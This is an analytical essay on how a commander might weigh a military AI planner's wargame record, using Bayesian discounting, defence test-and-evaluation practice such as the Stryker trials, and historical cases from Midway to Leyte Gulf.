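The 60 games now count the same as six successful sacrifices in war. As *From priors to performance* (2026) notes, the number of new cases that old data are worth is roughly the number of past cases multiplied by the discount. Six successes out of six give an upper bound of about 39 per cent on the failure rate, or about 35 per cent for an analyst who initially treats every failure rate as equally likely. The planner's perfect record is therefore consistent with it failing in a third of its real sacrifices.

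Applying both this discount and the correction for correlation would leave less than half a case, which is almost no evidence. An analyst who applies both has to avoid penalising the same flaw twice, because a simulator's quirks make its games resemble each other and also make them less like war.

Why a tenth? Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, offers a formula for the best discount. Past results steady an estimate by adding data, but they also pull it towards the old success rate, and the best discount balances the two. If *q* is the success rate in games and *w* the success rate in war, the mismatch between them is

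$$D=q\ln\frac{q}{w}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-w}$$

and *n* games count as *E* real cases, where

$$\frac{1}{E}=\frac{1}{n}+2D$$

If the planner's sacrifices work 90 per cent of the time in games and 70 per cent in war, *D* is about 0.116, 60 games count as four real cases, and a million games count as 4.3. If the war rate were 85 per cent, 60 games would count as 26. In one of Reznik's own examples, the success rate is 30 per cent in the past and 50 per cent now, and 1,000 past trials count as about six. He also shows that giving full weight to a large, badly matched set of past results is far worse than ignoring it.

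The discount need not be exact, since Reznik finds that even doubling it reduces accuracy only slightly. He derived the formula to predict a long series of new results, so the figures are only rough for a commander with one battle to fight. The larger problem is that the formula requires the success rate in war, which she hoped to learn from the games.

Another approach estimates the discount from the new data. Pawel, Aust and Held proved in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) that, under the usual assumptions, this method can end up ignoring past results completely but can never count them in full, even when old and new results agree. Before its first war, an AI planner has no combat results to compare with its wargame results, so the discount will be whatever the analyst assumed.

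### A ceiling on trust

The discount is an average over many possible wars, but the commander is fighting only one. Either the games resembled this war in the respects that her sacrifice depends on, or they did not. Suppose the chance that they did is 0.7. If so, the planner's sacrifices succeed 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise 30 per cent of the time. Her overall chance of success is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

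$$0.7\times 0.95+0.3\times 0.3=0.755$$

More games would estimate the 0.95 more accurately but would not change the 0.7, because the planner would compile the same record whether or not the real enemy behaves like the simulated one. Even if the planner never failed in a war that matched the games, the commander's chance would be only 79 per cent. On these figures, no exercise record could bring her to the 85 per cent she needs before she will hold back her spare force for the brigade.

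She could get there with better grounds for thinking the games resemble the war. If her confidence in that resemblance were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the ceiling would rise to about 0.89. An army with a fixed budget might therefore gain more from studying how the enemy has used its reserves, or how well past wargames predicted real combat, than from running another thousand games.

It could also try to raise the 0.3. The organisers could add games against enemies who behave quite differently, such as one who keeps his reserve at home and one who suspects bait. If the planner still did well, perhaps by calling off sacrifices that would not work, the analyst might increase the 0.3 to 0.5, which would raise the ceiling to about 0.82.

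Using only two cases is a simplification, because a war may resemble the games in some respects and not in others. *From priors to performance* describes a similar mixture used by medical statisticians. They put some weight on a prior built from old studies and the rest on a vague one, then change the weights as new results arrive. Early fighting could shift the commander's 0.7 in the same way. If the enemy has sent reserves into two smaller gaps in the line, as the simulated enemy would have done, the commander has reason to trust the games more than on day 1.

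### What a specific prediction adds on day 4

Evidence from the battle itself can take the commander past the ceiling, because it comes from the real enemy. Suppose she begins with an 80 per cent belief that the plan is sound, meaning that it will deliver the payoff. The planner lodged a prediction of the loss before day 1, and a sound plan would show that loss 90 per cent of the time. If failing plans would show the same loss 60 per cent of the time, then once it happens her belief becomes

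$$\frac{0.8\times 0.9}{0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.6}\approx 0.86$$

If failing plans would show it only 10 per cent of the time, the answer is about 97 per cent. The more specific the prediction, the lower that percentage tends to be, and the more the commander learns in either direction:

| How often failing plans show the predicted loss | Her belief if the loss happens as predicted | Her belief if it does not |
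|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 86% | 50% |
| 30% | 92% | 36% |
| 10% | 97% | 31% |

The top row covers a loss that the planner can cause itself, so she learns nothing from it. "The enemy takes the bridgehead by day 4" might belong in the second row, since weak garrisons often fall. A prediction in the bottom row would have to be more like "the enemy attacks from the east on day 3 and has two tank regiments of his reserve across the river by noon on day 4".

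Adding detail to a prediction also makes a sound plan less likely to match it exactly. If a sound plan would match only 45 per cent of the time, the commander's belief after a match would be 95 per cent instead of 97, still well above the 86 per cent from the vaguer prediction.

If she starts from the 75.5 per cent ceiling instead of 80 per cent, she reaches 82 per cent if the vague prediction comes true and about 97 per cent if the specific one does. So one specific prediction that comes true in this war can take her past the 85 per cent she needs, which no number of games could do.

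She also has to avoid counting related signs twice. Suppose the planner predicted that the bridgehead would fall and that the reserve would move. Under a failing plan, the reserve might move 60 per cent of the time overall, but 85 per cent of the time once the bridgehead has fallen, because enemies tend to exploit a success. If the reserve moves 95 per cent of the time after the fall under a sound plan, seeing it move multiplies her odds that the plan is sound by only about 1.1.

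### How defence testers combined the Stryker trials

Weapons testers also have to decide how far to rely on results from easier conditions. In developmental tests they check a design against its specifications under controlled conditions, and in operational tests soldiers or similar users try it under realistic conditions. Traditionally, the final assessment has used only operational results. Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman report in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models* that nearly every published reliability analysis of a major US weapon uses only these results, although the National Research Council has recommended in three studies that the Pentagon use all its test data.

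Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues tried this in *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, using 2003 data on the Stryker, a family of wheeled armoured vehicles. Two of the team worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that supports the Pentagon's testing office. The US Army wanted the Stryker to average at least 1,000 miles between system aborts, which are failures serious enough to take a vehicle out of service.

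| | Developmental tests | Operational tests |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 192,793 | 66,749 |
| System aborts | 131 | 68 |
| Miles per abort | 1,472 | 982 |

The operational tests lasted only two weeks, which left little data on some versions. The commander's vehicle had one abort in 8,494 miles, so the traditional estimate was 8,494 miles between aborts, with a 95 per cent interval from 1,525 to 335,495. But none of the six commander's vehicles had driven more than about 2,000 miles, and that version had averaged under 2,200 miles between aborts in the developmental tests. Dickinson and colleagues fitted a single model to both phases and all the versions, which lowered the estimate to 2,664 miles, with an interval from 1,291 to 5,346. They also estimated the reliability of the medical vehicle, which had no developmental data and no aborts, using data from the other seven versions.

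The model estimated that operational reliability was about 83 per cent of developmental reliability, with an interval from 53 to 126 per cent, so the data did not rule out an improvement. Dickinson and colleagues say that drops of 20 to 50 per cent are typical for vehicle programmes.

Borrowing the earlier data can also make a system look better than it did in its most realistic test. The infantry carrier averaged 857 miles between aborts in the operational tests, short of the 1,000 required, but the combined estimate was 1,302. Some of the increase may come from the combined model's different assumptions about how failures are spread over time, and the uncertainty intervals for both estimates include 1,000. But an official who saw only the combined estimate would probably have thought the vehicle had passed.

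Other assumptions in these models also affect their results. Dickinson and colleagues allowed that the Stryker might do better in operational tests, whereas Fronczyk and colleagues assumed that it could only do worse. In a second, invented example, Fronczyk and colleagues assumed that repairs between test phases always improve reliability. Their model then showed clear improvement in all four vehicles, while separate analyses of each phase showed clear improvement in only two. An army that assumed every update improved its planner could find improvement in the same way.

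The Stryker team used 68 operational aborts to measure the gap between the two kinds of test. An army with a new AI planner has records of many games but no sacrifices in combat, so it can't measure the corresponding gap. The Stryker's operational tests were also a kind of exercise, so the 83 per cent figure doesn't cover the further step into combat.

### Who chooses the numbers

The 60 games and 60 successes are the only numbers in the commander's calculation that anyone has counted, and even the successes depend on umpires' rulings. The army could measure the correlation between games if some of them ended in failure. The other numbers are judgements: the discount of a tenth, the 0.7 chance that the games resemble the war, the 30 per cent success rate if they don't, the 80 per cent starting belief, and the rates at which sound and failing plans show a given loss. Simulations can help estimate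 those rates, but only to the extent that they model the enemy correctly.

A guide by the Homeland Security Community of Best Practices mentions the classic objection to such methods that someone can choose a prior that guarantees a system will be accepted. A developer who persuaded the army to use 0.95 for the resemblance would raise the ceiling from 0.755 to about 0.92 without playing a single game.

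Defence testers have rules to limit this. Sieck and Kolsti (2023), in *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation*, say that experts should set the priors before anyone sees the test data, with a written record that everyone represented on the test team agreed to them. They also recommend repeating the analysis with a prior that assumes very little. *Bayesian Methods*, guidance from the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, tells testers to weight earlier data by its relevance and to avoid priors so strong that operational results could hardly change them. Freeman and Kerr (2023), in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, describe three ways to combine data on Stryker vehicles, including a fixed discount and one estimated partly from the data. Krometis, Provost and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation*, compared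 several such methods on the same vehicles. They measured how much each assumption influenced the result and stressed that testers need to be able to justify their assumptions.

We can run the same check for the bridgehead. If staff officers' estimates of the resemblance range from 0.5 to 0.9, the ceiling ranges from about 63 to 89 per cent, and it reaches the commander's 85 per cent only for estimates near the top of their range. The commander should see the whole range, because an average would hide the disagreement. The officers also need to give their estimates before the war, because by day 4 everyone in the headquarters will know which answer would justify the plan they have already followed.

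## How well have wargames foretold real combat?

The most that the commander could trust the planner depended on the chance that the games resembled her war, which was 0.7 in the example. An army could base that figure on how often earlier games forecast real battles correctly, but nobody has compiled that rate. Compiling it would take a representative list of games, with each game's forecast and what then happened. Curry (2020), in *Professional wargaming*, calls for studies of large samples of old games, but found that most operational-level games from the Cold War are still classified, lost or otherwise unavailable. Researchers have some tests of combat models on past battles, comparisons of old rule books, and famous stories, several of which are partly false.

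### Replaying old battles

Software that calculates who wins a battle is the easiest part of a wargame to test, because a researcher can enter the forces from a past battle and compare the result with history. Lawrence (1997), in *Validating A Combat Model (Part VIII)*, reports a test on 76 small battles fought between 1918 and 1983. His employer, the Dupuy Institute, owned and sold the model, but historians had gathered the battle data earlier for other purposes, and the institute published its results.

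On the first run, the model treated both armies as equally good at fighting. It predicted the result correctly in 68 per cent of the battles. The side with more soldiers won 67 per cent of them, so always picking that side would have been about as accurate.

Lawrence then worked out from each result how much better one side must have fought, entered that figure and ran the battles again. The share of correct results rose to 84 per cent. He admits that this would mean nothing if the figures for a given pair of armies varied wildly from battle to battle. His estimates of how far the adjusted model can be relied on differ by period:

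| Battles | Larger side won | Adjusted model picks the winner |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | 74% | about 70% |
| Second World War | 87% | about 80% |
| After 1945 | 47% | over 90% |

Counting soldiers therefore worked slightly better than the adjusted model for both world wars, although the designers had not built the model for the First World War. After 1945 the model was far better, but it relied heavily on the adjustment. In the Falklands War of 1982, for example, its first run predicted Argentine wins at Mount Longdon and Tumbledown and draws at Goose Green and Two Sisters. The British, who were attacking, won all four. To reproduce those results, Lawrence had to rate the British 1.7 to 2.4 times as effective as the Argentines.

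Those ratings are close enough to suggest that the British really did fight much better. But an army facing an enemy for the first time has no such rating, and the bridgehead plan needs one. Whether the armoured brigade can hold the road on day 6 depends on how well the enemy reserve fights when it turns round.

The model was less reliable on losses. A later article in the series, collected with the Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 49 U.S. Civil War battles*, gives the results after further corrections, which Lawrence had derived partly from the same battles. With those corrections, the model predicted the attacker's losses to within 5 percentage points in 60 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the period. Some of the worst errors involved armies that would accept almost any losses. At Tu-Vu in Indochina, the Viet Minh lost 1,200 of their 7,000 men taking a position,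 while the uncorrected model had predicted 208.

A rule of thumb in a 2014 US Army manual gives defenders a better than even chance of beating a force about three times their strength. In the same collection, the attacker advanced in all 42 divisional battles in the west in 1944 where it had odds of at least 2.7 to 1. An umpire who followed the manual would let a weak garrison hold out far too often.

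Exercises with real soldiers are biased too. *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (Dupuy, 1990) cites the British analyst David Rowland, who compared field trials with over 100 small battles. Defenders' rifle fire almost always stopped attacks in the trials, but attacks in the historical battles often succeeded. Rowland found that troops under real fire performed seven to ten times worse than in the trials. Dupuy concluded that exercises are useless for validating combat models. That seems too strong, because an army can correct for an error whose size it knows, but Rowland's finding does mean that a forecast shouldn't use a garrison's staying power in an exercise without correcting it.

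### The same shot under different rules

Curry compared tactical rule books published between 1976 and 1984, when NATO armies were preparing to fight the Soviet Union in Germany. For what appeared to be the same shot in a tank battle, the rules gave chances from 6 to 96 per cent, and for an anti-tank missile, from 26 to 83 per cent. He did not check the figures against combat, and he picked these cases because they were easy to compare. But with figures this far apart, most of the rule books must have been badly wrong. If a planner's sacrifice depended on a few tanks holding a crossroads, the choice of rule book could determine whether it looked brilliant or reckless.

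Sometimes the person who supplies the numbers has a stake in them. Before the United States entered the Second World War, its army tested new units in large manoeuvres. According to Caffrey, the head of the tank-destroyer programme wrote the guide that umpires used to judge how deadly tank destroyers were. The guide overstated their power, so the manoeuvres made them seem effective, and commanders then used them too aggressively in early battles, with tragic results. A developer who supplies both an AI planner and the simulator that scores it is in much the same position.

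Rule books can also omit something important. While playing a hobby game with detailed supply rules, Curry noticed that Soviet divisions before 1973 had only about 250 trucks each, compared with 1,500 vehicles in 1980. He calculated that a Soviet invasion of western Europe would have run out of supplies in three days. None of the professional games he could examine had included this shortage. No war tested his calculation either, so we don't know whether it was more accurate than those games.

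Even deciding whether a game was wrong can be hard. Curry discusses a 2003 board game in which Russia sent perhaps 150,000 troops into Ukraine and NATO immediately sent as many to oppose them. In 2020, with the smaller war of 2014 in mind, he called the game's assumptions about scale completely wrong. Two years later Russia invaded with at least that many troops, although NATO sent none. Whether the game was right depends on which war it was meant to predict, which its designer had not said.

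### Stories that improved in the telling

Caffrey's history compares many wargames with the wars that followed. He describes successes and failures but gives no overall success rate. It would be unwise to calculate one from his examples, because people retell the games that were dramatically right or wrong and forget the rest.

Some of the best stories of wargames foretelling combat are inaccurate. In Caffrey's account, Russian generals played out an invasion of East Prussia in April 1914, and the German side surrounded and destroyed their southern army. Four months later, the Germans did the same at Tannenberg. *The Art of War(games)* (Breeze, 2025), a student paper on American wargames, repeats the story. Halstead's *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, draws on recent research on Russian sources and describes a very different game. It began with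 a German attack that nearly defeated one Russian army. The Russians recovered after three German corps left for France, and the game ended as the Russians started to invade East Prussia. The Russian general staff had held the game mainly to persuade sceptical commanders that its deployment plan was right.

Halstead also corrects the claim in the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook that a British game of 1905 anticipated Germany's plan to attack through Belgium. The organisers had written that attack into the scenario, and had assumed it would come several months into a war and involve only about seven corps. British planners held these assumptions for years, although the game had not tested them.

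Caffrey disputes another writer's suggestion that two Pentagon games in 1964 foretold an American defeat in Vietnam. He read the declassified reports and found that the games covered only the first few months of American involvement. In the second game, the American side also immediately bombed a long list of targets and mined North Vietnam's ports, but the United States went on to follow a different strategy.

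All three errors made a game look more predictive than it was. An army that estimated the 0.7 from well-known cases would probably set it too high.

Caffrey's figures for Operation Otto, a German game of the invasion of the Soviet Union, are useful because they separate the early steps from the payoff:

| By early November | In the game | In 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet divisions destroyed | 240 | 248 |
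| Soviet divisions remaining | 60 | 220 |

The Germans also advanced about as far as they had in the game. But the players had not allowed for the new divisions that the Soviets raised after the invasion, and the Soviet losses did not cause the expected collapse. Someone who scored only the advance and the enemy's losses would have missed this error and rated the forecast superb. A planner could likewise foresee every step up to day 5 and still be wrong about the trap on day 6.

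### The Ardennes, 1940

Germany's attack in the west in May 1940 is the most encouraging of the well-known cases. Like the bridgehead plan, it relied on bait. An attack on the Netherlands and Belgium drew the French and British armies north, and the main German force then came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes and cut them off.

Vego's (2012) history of German war gaming describes how the army's general staff tried out the Ardennes thrust at Zossen, near Berlin, in the last days of 1939. Colonel Ulrich Liss, who headed its intelligence department for western armies, commanded the Allied side and had to decide as the enemy would. The thrust proved very effective. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Ernest May's history *Strange Victory*, Liss judged the Allied reaction correctly because he had spent years studying French and British doctrine.

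In the real campaign, the Allies took far too long to recognise the northern attack as a diversion, according to University of Sydney's *Ernest May, ‘Strange Victory’*, and Bernstein puts the French delay at four days. Both pieces are also reviews of May's book, so the three reviews amount to a single source.

The game's influence on the decision is less certain than its accuracy. Caffrey writes that games held by General Erich von Manstein seemed to convince Hitler to order the bolder plan. Quarterly Review's *victory in the west 1940 accident or design* stresses that Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, at first opposed the plan and that Hitler had to intervene to get it adopted. Other games before the attack exposed problems that the army did not solve. On 24 April a panzer corps commander, Georg-Hans Reinhardt, found serious flaws in the plan for moving the tanks to the Meuse. Four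 days before the attack, his superiors changed the deployment and left him with only two routes.

Two decades later, analysts at NATO's military headquarters replayed the 1940 campaign on a computer model called ATLAS. Dupuy says the model put the Allies on the Rhine, which seemed reasonable given their larger numbers and better tanks. The analysts adjusted the model and ran it again, and this time the Allies reached Berlin. They decided the campaign was a poor test because weapons had changed so much since then. Dupuy, who built rival models, blamed ATLAS for failing to represent the German strategy or how well each army fought.

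Liss's game and ATLAS covered the same campaign. Liss knew how French and British generals thought and could see that they would take the bait. ATLAS mostly compared forces and did not capture the plan's central idea. For an AI planner's exercises to provide any evidence about whether bait will work, the enemy side needs a player like Liss, human or software, and the record should show why anyone believes that the player resembles the real enemy.

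Vego also describes what may be the closest historical parallel to a predicted setback. In July 1939 Halder led a rehearsal of the invasion of Poland, in which Polish forces around Poznan broke out against the German Eighth Army. They did so on 9 September, and a German division protecting the army's flank helped to defeat them. Vego does not say how likely the planners thought the breakout was, so the case would be weak evidence in an exercise record. But it does show that a game can alert an army to a specific danger before a war.

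### The US Navy's games and the Pacific war

Admiral Nimitz's remark that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise is probably the most quoted evidence that wargames can foretell a war. Curry compared the US Naval War College's 1936 rules with what happened in the Pacific and found several important errors. The rules left out the long-range Long Lance torpedo because American intelligence did not know about it, and until 1943 the US Navy attributed its hits to submarines. Curry also cites research showing that many of the scenarios were unlike the war that followed.

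The games were right on the more general point that an advance across the Pacific would take years. At first the players assumed that the fleet would dash across, win one great battle and relieve the Philippines. As the college improved its treatment of supply, the expected length of the advance grew from days to months and then to years. Caffrey says the games also made clear the need for forward bases.

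The college's teachers knew little about Japanese weapons and training, so, according to Caffrey, they gave the Japanese side different strengths and weaknesses in each game. Students could not learn the right answer from the previous class and had to discover during play what the enemy did well. A few months into the war, Nimitz sent two officers to find out whether any of the games had been close to the truth. They found two games that matched current intelligence and brought back the plans from those years.

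This was an excellent way to prepare officers, but the two matches shouldn't count as successful predictions. With enough versions of Japan on file, some were bound to be close, and the officers chose those two after they had learned from intelligence what to look for. Similarly, if an AI planner has played against a hundred different enemies, someone will be able to find an exercise that resembles the real war once it starts.

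The US Marine Corps could check its games more directly, against its own landings. During the 1930s it used games and exercises to develop its methods for attacking defended beaches, but early landings such as Tarawa in 1943 did not go as the games had indicated. The Marines revised the games after each landing. Soon the games' results were so close to the actual casualties and the time needed to take an island that one Marine called it "eerie". The game for the next landing was badly wrong about both casualties and time.

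Japanese doctrine had changed, which Caffrey attributes to a Japanese wargame that ended in Japan's defeat. The Japanese decided to inflict as many casualties as possible, in the hope that a tired United States would offer better terms. The Marines had not changed their method, and the players on the Japanese side of their game were still following the old doctrine. The Marines' earlier forecasts had been accurate, but that record could not show when the accuracy would end. This was true even though the record came from real landings, which ought to be better evidence than any number of exercises.

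### Sunk ships that sailed again

The Japanese wargame before the Battle of Midway in June 1942 is the standard example of an ignored warning. Caffrey writes that American aircraft sank two Japanese carriers in the game, but Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki overruled the umpires, and the restored carriers helped to capture Midway in the game. Weeks later, the Americans sank the same two carriers and two more in the real battle. Ugaki was chief of staff of the Combined Fleet. Caffrey mistakenly calls him the commander of the carrier force, which Chuichi Nagumo led.

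The story goes back to Mitsuo Fuchida, a Japanese naval airman who was at the battle, but his version is more complicated. He wrote that land-based aircraft scored nine hits in the game. Ugaki cut the number to three, which saved one of the carriers, and the other reappeared in a later game about the next campaign. In the battle itself, aircraft flying from Midway hit none of the carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. The umpire's first ruling was therefore nearly right about the danger but wrong about its source, and Ugaki had some grounds for thinking nine hits too many.

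He could also have had a good reason for restoring a ship, since sending half the officers home on the first morning of a landing rehearsal would teach them little. Restoring the ship becomes a problem when someone treats the successful landing as evidence that the plan will work. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* reports that Japanese officers between the wars did use games as evidence for plans their leaders already favoured.

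Wargames have not always foretold real combat well. Caffrey says that in a wargame before Pearl Harbor, officers playing the American side spotted the approaching Japanese fleet, which won but with unacceptable losses. The planners changed the plan and got better results when they played it again. The real attack succeeded as an operation but failed as strategy, because the game had not covered how the American public would respond.

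Sixty years after Midway, the US military reversed its own simulated losses in Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that cost about 250 million dollars and combined a wargame with live training for thousands of troops. Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy, a Gulf state resembling Iran or Iraq. Breeze writes that Van Riper's forces sank 19 American ships in the first ten minutes, including an aircraft carrier. The adjudicator ruled that this "wouldn't have happened", refloated the ships and restricted what the enemy could do. The American side then won, and Van Riper stepped down.

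One reason was that the organisers needed the ships for the live training. Breeze thinks they also wanted results that would support the coming invasion of Iraq, and that the failed game influenced decisions about it, but he offers little evidence for either claim. The invasion did not test the game's most famous result, because Iraq made no comparable attack on the American fleet in 2003. The insurgency that followed shows that a weaker enemy can cause serious trouble, but it matches the game much more loosely than people sometimes suggest.

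If an AI planner had run the American side and forecast that it would lose up to 20 ships on the first day and still win, the final result would have confirmed both predictions. The record would show a full recovery from a large predicted setback, even though the adjudicator had brought the ships back. Besides each game's forecast and result, the record therefore has to include every reversed ruling, every unit returned to play and every restriction on the enemy, with the time and the name of the person responsible.

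### Eight games and a plan that nobody followed

Before Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023, US officers ran eight major tabletop games to test plans for it. In the games' best case, The Washington Post reported that December, Ukrainian forces reached the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days. The actual offensive stalled far short of the coast, in fighting that combined First World War-style trenches with drones. Ukrainian officials concluded that the games had failed, because war "doesn't work like that now".

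Halstead recounts professional wargamers' reply that the Ukrainians did not adopt the plan the games had produced. If so, the Ukrainians' failure doesn't show that this plan would have failed. But the reply doesn't show that the games were right either, since the Ukrainians would have faced the drones and trenches whichever plan they followed. Nobody can now find out how the games' plan would have gone.

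An AI planner's developer could use the same excuse after almost any defeat, because commanders rarely follow a plan exactly. If the commander sends her spare force across the river on day 4 and the trap fails, the developer can blame her. The planner should therefore list in advance the changes to the plan that would cancel its forecast. The list might include "the brigade leaves a day late," but it should not include "the commander keeps her spare force in place."

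### Made for teaching, used as proof

Many wargamers would say it is unfair to judge games by how well they predict combat, because they design games to teach people and explore problems. Breeze argues that learning matters more than winning or losing. Curry lists many errors but still considers professional games invaluable, because they give leaders practice in making decisions under pressure and help them see the other side's point of view. Both claims can be true of a game that predicts badly. Naval War College students had to work out Japan's strengths, and they learned something useful even when their version of Japan was wrong.

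A US Army training handbook from the late 1990s, quoted in a reader's comment on Dupuy's talk, likewise says that simulations used to train headquarters staff "must not be used" to validate war plans. It says they are only about 80 to 85 per cent faithful to real-world conditions and leave out details of leadership, morale and weather. It does not explain how anyone measured that percentage. Dupuy himself wanted predictive models, and thought a sound one should identify the winner in about four out of five past battles.

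The two sides disagree less than it seems, since they are mostly talking about different kinds of games. Vego explains that German officers between the wars had separate names for educational games, which taught officers doctrine or a senior commander's views, and testing games, which explored new ideas. In practice, a single game often served both purposes. Halstead adds that organisers may also use a game to spread a message, as the Russian general staff did in 1914.

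A commander who trusts an AI planner because of its exercises is using them to predict combat, whatever their designers intended. If the designers meant them for teaching, the results may make the planner look better or worse than it is. Vego describes how the director of a German game fed in reports to keep it tense and give the players new decisions. A director who wants the staff to practise closing a trap may send the enemy reserve to the river every time, which would make the planner's bait look more effective than it is, just as a quirk in the simulator could.

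Teaching games can also make a force look worse than it is. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, a resident enemy force fights visiting units. According to StrategyPage (2004), many soldiers found it tougher than the Iraqi army, and at least one unit that had done very well in Iraq was badly beaten when it returned to the center. Such a strong enemy is useful for training, but a planner that lost half its garrisons there and gained nothing might still do well against an ordinary opponent, so the army could be wrong to reject it because of that result.

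The qualities that make a game good for teaching also make its results persuasive. *Forging Wargamers*, a Marine Corps University book, says that players remember the pivotal decisions for the rest of their lives. Halstead warns that games can be so immersive that decision-makers take a game's conclusions further than its organisers intended. Officers who have watched a planner give up a town and then trap an enemy corps in a game may remember that success on day 4 of a real battle but forget that the umpire helped.

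An army that wants proof would have to reserve some games for testing. It could label each game as teaching or testing before play and score only the test games, in which the enemy side may try anything and nobody restores lost units. The teaching games would still be worth keeping because they show what kinds of plan the planner tends to propose, but an analyst should discount them much more heavily.

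The army could also test the adjudication software before using it to test the planner. Lawrence's method would work if the sample included battles in which one side deliberately gave ground or offered bait, including both successes and failures. Software that, like ATLAS, puts the Allies on the Rhine in 1940 would have marked the German plan as a blunder, and it might also mark down a sound plan for sacrificing the bridgehead.

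## What does a sacrifice need in combat that an exercise may not test?

Japan used four aircraft carriers as bait at Leyte Gulf in October 1944. The Americans went after the carriers and sank all four, as the Japanese had expected, but Japan gained nothing in return. American interrogators questioned the Japanese admirals a year later, so we know a good deal about what each of them had expected and how little he knew during the battle.

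### The decoy carriers

American troops landed on the Philippine island of Leyte on 20 October, and the Japanese navy planned to destroy their transports and supply ships in Leyte Gulf. According to *H-038-2*, an account by the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, Vice Admiral Takeo Kurita had the strongest Japanese force, with five battleships, 12 cruisers and 15 destroyers. He was to reach the gulf from the north through the San Bernardino Strait. Vice Admiral Shoji Nishimura was to sacrifice a smaller force in the Surigao Strait to draw the US Seventh Fleet south. Vice Admiral Jisaburo Ozawa was to bring four carriers down from Japan to lure away Admiral William Halsey's US Third Fleet, which had 17 carriers and six modern battleships.

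Ozawa's carriers were worth less than they looked because they had only about 110 aircraft between them. The navy had sent many of their planes to defend Formosa (now Taiwan) earlier that month. In October 1945, he told the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey that he had expected to lose his whole fleet, had given the lure a "50-50 chance", and would have been satisfied if Kurita had destroyed the transports (*Interrogation Nav No. 55*). Nobody had recorded that forecast before the battle, but if he had invented it afterwards, he would probably have chosen a more impressive one.

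On 24 October American aircraft attacked Kurita's ships for most of the day and sank the Musashi, one of the two largest battleships in the world. At about 4 p.m. Kurita turned back west. Some forty minutes later the Americans sighted Ozawa's carriers. Kurita turned east again at 5.15 p.m., but Halsey's pilots had exaggerated the damage to Kurita's force, and Halsey concluded that it was beaten. That night he went north with his battleships and his three available carrier groups, and left nothing to guard the San Bernardino Strait.

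The next day Halsey's aircraft flew 527 sorties against Ozawa. All four carriers sank, and about 3,400 of the men aboard them died. Kurita had come through the strait unopposed. Off Samar he ran into a group of small American escort carriers and fought it for more than two hours. He spent much of the morning gathering his scattered ships, and at 12.36 p.m. he gave up the attack on the gulf and turned north. The British Naval Staff's *Battle Summary No. 40* (1947) concludes that the carriers "had been sacrificed in vain".

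### Why Kurita turned back

Kurita didn't know that the bait had worked. Ozawa's flagship had reported that it was under attack, but its transmitter was faulty. A radio station on Formosa picked up parts of the messages, but Tokyo and Kurita heard nothing. Kurita learned that Ozawa had been in action only after he himself had turned north. The Naval Staff blame this "small mechanical failure" for the collapse of the whole plan.

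That may overstate the transmitter's importance. In the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Interrogation Nav No. 9*, Kurita called his decision a momentary one. He expected heavy air attacks in the gulf, where his ships would have little room to manoeuvre, and doubted that he could do any good there. He also thought the transports mattered less once the American landing had succeeded. News from Ozawa would have removed some of his worries about aircraft, but it would not have changed his doubts about the value of attacking the transports.

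His chief of staff, Tomiji Koyanagi, gave six reasons in the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Interrogation Nav No. 35*. One was that going on would use more fuel, but Kurita said fuel played no part. Another was a report that the Americans had almost destroyed Nishimura's force, but Kurita said he had received no such news. The two men had been on the same ship and were questioned within about a week of each other, yet they disagreed about why the plan failed. Reviewers of a much less famous battle will therefore often struggle to say which part of an AI planner's forecast was wrong.

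Kurita could also go north to look for carriers and still appear to be following orders. According to Koyanagi, he was to attack the shipping in the gulf, but if he met an American carrier force on the way, he was to fight it to the finish. Looking for carriers also suited his training. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-038-1* points out that attacking transports went against decades of Japanese doctrine, which stressed battles between fleets.

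Osprey Publishing's *The Myths of the Battle of Leyte Gulf*, an article about a new history of the battle, argues that Kurita was right to refuse to waste thousands of lives. By its account, the invasion force had long since landed, and only 28 cargo ships and 23 landing ships remained in the gulf. The United States built more than 2,700 cargo ships of that type during the war, so the loss would hardly have mattered.

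The two accounts differ on what Kurita would have met in the gulf. The Naval Staff describe battleships short of ammunition and destroyers short of torpedoes, while Osprey Publishing describes a force larger than his own with hundreds of aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the battleships still had plenty of shells but few that could pierce armour, and historians dispute even that. The value of the target is easier to settle, because most of the troops and supplies were ashore by 25 October. Even if Kurita had carried out his part of the plan in full, Japan would probably have exchanged four carriers for some replaceable cargo ships. A planner's file should therefore record both the intended benefit and how much it will be worth on the day it arrives. In the bridgehead example, cutting off the reserve on day 6 would gain little if the enemy had brought up a second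 reserve by then.

### How the links multiply

A sacrifice works only if several things happen in turn, like links in a chain. Here they are for the bridgehead, with invented chances, beside what happened at Leyte:

| Link | Chance for the bridgehead | At Leyte Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| The loss stays within its limit | 0.9 | Held. Ozawa expected to lose everything and lost seven ships |
| The enemy sees the opening in time | 0.8 | Held, but only late on 24 October |
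| The enemy reads it as hoped and commits his forces | 0.7 | Held. Halsey went north |
| Friendly forces exploit it in time | 0.8 | Failed. Kurita turned back |

Each link looks fairly safe, but the plan needs all four:

$$0.9\times 0.8\times 0.7\times 0.8\approx 0.40$$

A plan can be likely to fail even when each of its steps is more likely than not to succeed. For the whole plan to have the 85 per cent chance of success that the commander wants, each of the four links would need a chance of about 96 per cent.

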